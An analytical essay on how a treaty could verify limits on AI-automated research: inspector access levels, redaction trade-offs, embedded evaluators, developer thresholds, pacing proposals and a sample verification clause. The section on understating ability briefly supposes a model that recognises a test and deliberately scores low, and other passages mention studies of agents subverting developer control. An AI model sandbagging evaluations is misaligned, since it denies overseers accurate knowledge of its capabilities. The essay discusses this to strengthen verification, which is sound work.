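METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration is wide even though Anthropic opened its records. For a rival state, the width of the range would depend on how much the assessor could see. There are roughly four levels of access: tests of released models, supervised tests of internal models, inspectors inside the laboratories, and intelligence gathered without consent.

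### What an assessor can learn at each level

Anyone can test a released model. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI didn't need China's consent, because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. An assessor could give a downloaded model the NanoGPT task just as easily, with whatever scaffold and budget brought out its full ability.

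The score would be only a lower limit on the rival's research automation. The rival's laboratories may have stronger models that they haven't released, and they probably use far more compute to run them. Mowshowitz quotes a loose estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies run their own models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. An outsider who had only Anthropic's public models could have mistaken the company's acceleration for a single jump.

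In a supervised test, the rival runs its strongest declared model at a secure site and inspectors choose the tasks. Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises this practice, partly because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. If a model does research for three months before inspectors test it, a quarter of a twelve-month breakout could already be over. An agreement should therefore require the test when a model starts doing research, whether or not the developer releases it.

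Even a well-timed test measures the model apart from the laboratory, so it can't show whether researchers give the model whole projects or only small pieces of code, or how long its experiments wait for chips. Inspectors inside the laboratory can find out. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores, compute figures, forecasts for a future model, and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. With such records, an assessor can estimate the research speed multiplier instead of inferring it from test scores.

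A treaty would also need inspectors to compare developers with one another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent. It assesses the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes, and it covers all four companies over the same month. The report does not measure research speed, but it shows that competitors will sometimes let in the same outsiders.

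Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the rival's permission. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that they improve their collection on foreign AI development and develop ways to monitor compute unilaterally. Cold War arms control depended heavily on methods like these. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means" of verification, chiefly satellites. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show whether people or AI are doing the research inside. Stolen documents or a well-placed informant might reveal this, but a government that accused its rival on such evidence would have to choose between convincing others and protecting its source.

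Intelligence is still necessary because the other three levels cover only what the rival declares. An inspector with full access to every declared laboratory might notice that some researchers or chips were missing, but would learn nothing else about a hidden laboratory.

### Showing less than the full ability

A state that faces a limit on research automation has a reason to understate how well its models can do research. It could give inspectors poor tools, a small compute budget, or a version of the model trained to do badly at research. A model might also underperform without instruction from the state, if it recognised the test and had learned to score low. Before an agreement, a state may instead have a reason to overstate this ability. A state that seems close to automating its research can demand better terms, because its rival has more to fear from a race.

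Inspectors have some defences. They can build their own scaffold, train the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, and compare its score with records of its everyday work. Those records are probably the hardest evidence to fake, because a laboratory short of chips wouldn't devote a fifth of them to agents that couldn't do research. A poor score alongside heavy use would therefore need explaining.

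These checks make ability harder to hide, but they can't prove that a model isn't hiding any. An agreement that depends on an upper limit on ability should therefore treat a rival's models as somewhat better than their scores.

### Evidence that helps the other side

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows the conflict between providing evidence and keeping secrets. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

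Much of the missing material is what a treaty partner would most want to read, including forecasts of future models' performance and, as Mowshowitz points out, the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Without that analysis, an outsider can't tell whether a doubling of speed is close to the limit or the start of a larger increase.

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough of a state's arming to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's own security. If no amount of monitoring does both, the states reach no agreement. They find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

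The trade-off is harsher for measuring research automation than for counting chips. Counting chips doesn't teach an inspector how to make more of them, but an inspector who finds out why a laboratory became faster has learned something that could make another laboratory faster. By Gan's formula, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. If an inspection leaked methods worth one month of that lead, the follower would need about 11, so the leader would lose about a month of breakout time in exchange for a better measurement of it.

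One option is to give inspectors broad access but limit what they report, perhaps to whether a state is above or below an agreed level. But the other government would then have to trust a verdict without knowing the reasons for it, and the inspectors would still go home remembering what they saw. Outside readers of METR's published conclusions also have to trust them without knowing the reasons, and these readers still disagree about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI.

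### Evaluators inside companies

Arrangements for outside evaluators changed quickly in late 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it didn't do so and redacted nothing.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company no longer has a veto over what they publish. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, and it supplies their equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the goal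 is for evaluators to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does. An assessor of research automation would need compute and training details, both of which Anthropic says it can't make public.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a protocol with a secure on-site environment, interviews with employees, a way to settle disputes, and cooling-off periods for assessors with possible conflicts of interest. The projects are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Neither project is meant to measure research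 automation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of the assessors, thinks the narrowed access may leave it unable to reach a conclusion.

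Apollo could say so because it had negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential, and it would be at least as important between states. An inspector who can't publish the evidence can still report being kept out of a building, and the other government can decide how to interpret that.

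Treaty inspections would also use the same kinds of records, secure rooms, interviews, and rules on what inspectors may take away, but the motives would differ. Anthropic invited METR in because it wanted outsiders to vouch for it, and METR had no competing laboratory. A treaty inspector might work for a government that would gain from learning the developer's secrets. A cooling-off period can stop an evaluator from joining a competitor straight away, but it's little use when the evaluator's own government is the competitor. Inspectors from third countries would help if enough of them had the expertise.

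Companies can also end or narrow these arrangements with few consequences. A treaty would have to define the access in advance and treat a refusal as seriously as a bad result. Otherwise, a state planning a breakout would cut off access before starting one.

### The thresholds companies use

An agreement also needs to specify what level of automation triggers a response. The large American developers already set such levels in their safety policies, and Anthropic recently had to decide whether it had reached its own.

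*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is a model that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. The second is a doubled rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline. The baseline takes account of both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it sustained before it had such help. For the doubling to count, AI must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of it, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

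Whether Anthropic had met the second test was disputed for months. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's August risk report called it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. On 6 November Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's findings and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

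On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about a trend. If a treaty used the word "threshold" this loosely, each side could choose whichever meaning suited it.

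In another filing, on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Anthropic has full access to its own records and a strong interest in getting the answer right, so inspectors in a foreign laboratory would probably notice later still. Anthropic tries to allow for the delay in its policy by counting acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed. That works for a company judging itself, but in a treaty it would mean acting against a state based on a forecast.

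Google DeepMind and OpenAI define their levels differently. The table uses the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Developer | Level based on acceleration or assistance | Level based on full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | A model could replace all research staff at a competitive cost |
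| Google DeepMind | AI substantially accelerates progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A model could do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a comparable cost |
| OpenAI | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

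These differences would matter most under a compute cap. OpenAI's level for assistance concerns labour uplift, while the other two companies' levels for acceleration concern overall progress. If labour and experiments have equal weights and σ is 0.5, research effort on fixed chips can at most double. A capped state could then meet one half of OpenAI's test for full automation, by having AI researchers better than any person, but never the other half, which requires producing new models five times as fast.

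Crossing the threshold also has limited consequences. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity, use AI to search those records for threats from insiders (both people and AI systems), and step up its security research, but it has not promised to slow down. Its policy recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

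### Proposals to limit automated research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law built on five principles, one of which is a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. A developer with a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

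In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If the wait were 14 days throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks respectively. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that the dangerous stretch would take six more generations of Claude, and even then the waits would total only 84 days.

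A waiting period has another weakness as a treaty rule. The stronger model already exists while its owner waits, so a state could begin a breakout within hours by putting it to work. Inspectors would also need to know what every copy of the model was doing. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute used for AI research. A state could switch chips from serving customers to research almost as quickly, but the customers would notice, and inspectors already monitoring the data centres would have a good chance of noticing too.

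IFP proposes a more conditional approach. It is partly a response to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. IFP's approach would specify in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a developer exceeded that level, the government would give it incentives to move chips and people to safety work or to deploying existing AI more widely. IFP doesn't set the levels, and it notes that AI could still improve much faster than it does today under this kind of pacing.

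*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal developed through a workshop, recommends measures for when AI significantly automates or accelerates AI development. Developers would keep understanding the safety-critical details of how they build their systems, detect AI agents that misuse compute, promptly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft. The proposal does not limit the speed of development. Rival governments could probably agree to these measures more easily than to a speed limit, since neither side would lose its position. The measures would do little to lengthen breakout time, though better security would slow copying.

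Amodei's proposal is mainly domestic. He regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he supports coordinating with China on safety. Lifland thinks domestic action alone cannot make the risk very low, because that would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead. He thinks the United States would therefore need an agreement with China. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

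### How a clause could work

No treaty text yet contains a detailed limit on research speed. A clause assembled from these proposals and from METR's methods might look like this:

1. **What inspectors measure.** On the day the agreement starts, both states choose an existing open model as a reference. From then on, inspectors compare how fast researchers get through new tasks with the state's best current model and with the reference model, using the same number of chips. METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 had much the same design. Inspectors also read records of how the laboratories use their research chips.
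2. **Who measures it.** A resident team drawn from both states and from third countries does the work. Both governments approve the methods but see only the results.
3. **How often.** The team tests each new model before it starts doing research, and repeats the comparison at fixed intervals.
4. **The margin.** The clause takes effect at an action level, set below the research speed that the states actually want to avoid.
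5. **What a crossing triggers.** The consequences come in steps, beginning with another test.

A reference model removes the dispute about baselines that has made Anthropic's acceleration so hard to interpret. For both states, a multiplier of 1 means that research goes as fast as it would with the reference model. A state that already had a stronger unreleased model would score above 1 on the first day and so have less room below the limit. The clause would still need a wide range of tasks, and it would miss any skill that the tasks left out.

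The third and fourth parts depend on each other. Research can speed up between two tests, and each test can come out too low, so the action level has to allow for both:

action level = limit / (growth between tests × error factor)

Suppose the limit is a multiplier of 1.7, the illustrative point at which an agreement between equals stopped working in the deterrence calculation. Anthropic's staff reported a labour uplift that tripled in six months. If uplift grew at that rate and chips were held constant, research speed would rise by about 11% a month under Tadepalli's formula. The table gives the action level for three intervals between tests. The error of 47% comes from Anthropic's index, where the top of the confidence interval lies that far above the central estimate.

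| Time between tests | Rise in research speed | Action level, exact test | Action level, 10% error | Action level, 47% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| 3 months | 35% | 1.26 | 1.14 | 0.85 |
| 6 months | 83% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

An action level below 1 is useless, because a state would trigger it even if its best model were no better than the reference. On these figures, testing twice a year can't work even with a perfect instrument, and with an instrument as imprecise as the index, even monthly tests would put the action level barely above 1. The growth figure comes from informal polls and may well be too high. If labour uplift only doubled in six months, the action level for quarterly tests without error would be 1.40 instead of 1.26.

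METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a treaty team testing every month couldn't start from nothing each time. It would need permanent staff, ready-made tasks and a continuous feed of records. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability would be essential here because a state accused of crossing the level would immediately ask for a retest.

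Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If each monthly test had a 5% chance of wrongly putting a compliant state above the action level, that state would face a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two high results in a row would cut the chance to under 3% if the errors were independent, but it would delay the response to a real crossing by a month.

For this reason, the first high result should lead only to a second test with wider access. If the second test confirmed the result, the state would have to move some research chips to other uses and hold back its newest models from research, as IFP and Amodei suggest for companies. If it refused, the other state would be free to restart its programme. In Gan's model, the threat of this restart deters a breakout. The clause shouldn't treat exceeding the level as cheating in itself, because a state could exceed it through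 research that the agreement allowed.

### Gaming the measure

People will try to manipulate any number that has consequences. The share of research that AI leads would be an especially poor basis for a clause, because a laboratory could lower it by putting a person nominally in charge of each project without changing the work. The laboratory could also record research agents as customer services, or choose a slow model as its "best" one for the comparison.

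A more careful state might train a stronger model, keep it out of research, and pass every test until the day it broke out. The inspectors' results would all be correct but would give no warning. The clause therefore has to cover models when a developer finishes training them, as well as how researchers currently use them.

Using several measures makes cheating harder because a state has to keep them all consistent. A state that faked its test scores would also have to explain where its chips' running time went, why its researchers were starting so many experiments, and how its released models kept improving. But each added measure also shows inspectors more of what a state may want to keep secret, so the states that distrust each other most, and would want the most measures, would also be the least willing to accept them.

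### Whether parity in automation can be verified

A ceiling applies to each state separately. A stricter agreement might aim for parity, so that neither state could get ahead of the other. Parity works well for chips, because a state can hand over or switch off its surplus and inspectors can count what is left. A state whose models are better at research can't hand over that advantage without giving its rival the models, and even if it switched them off, its researchers would still know how they built them.

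The states could instead offset unequal automation by limiting the chips of the more automated state. In Tadepalli's formula, a state with twice its rival's research labour would do research at the same speed if it had 43% as many chips. But if inspectors could only establish that the labour advantage was between 1.5 and 3 times, that figure could be anywhere from 61% down to 26%. A government is unlikely to give up more than a third of its chips, and perhaps almost three-quarters, on such evidence. The rule would also reward states for hiding their automation, because a state that appeared less automated could keep more chips.

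An agreement could make more modest use of the measurement by capping both states' chips equally and using estimates of automation to decide how fast each state must be able to detect a breakout and respond. Even an imprecise estimate would be useful, because a cautious government can plan for the top of the range. If a rival's multiplier might be as high as 3, the government would prepare for a breakout between equally matched states to take four months instead of twelve. If it needed two months to restart its own programme, it would have to detect the breakout within the first two months.
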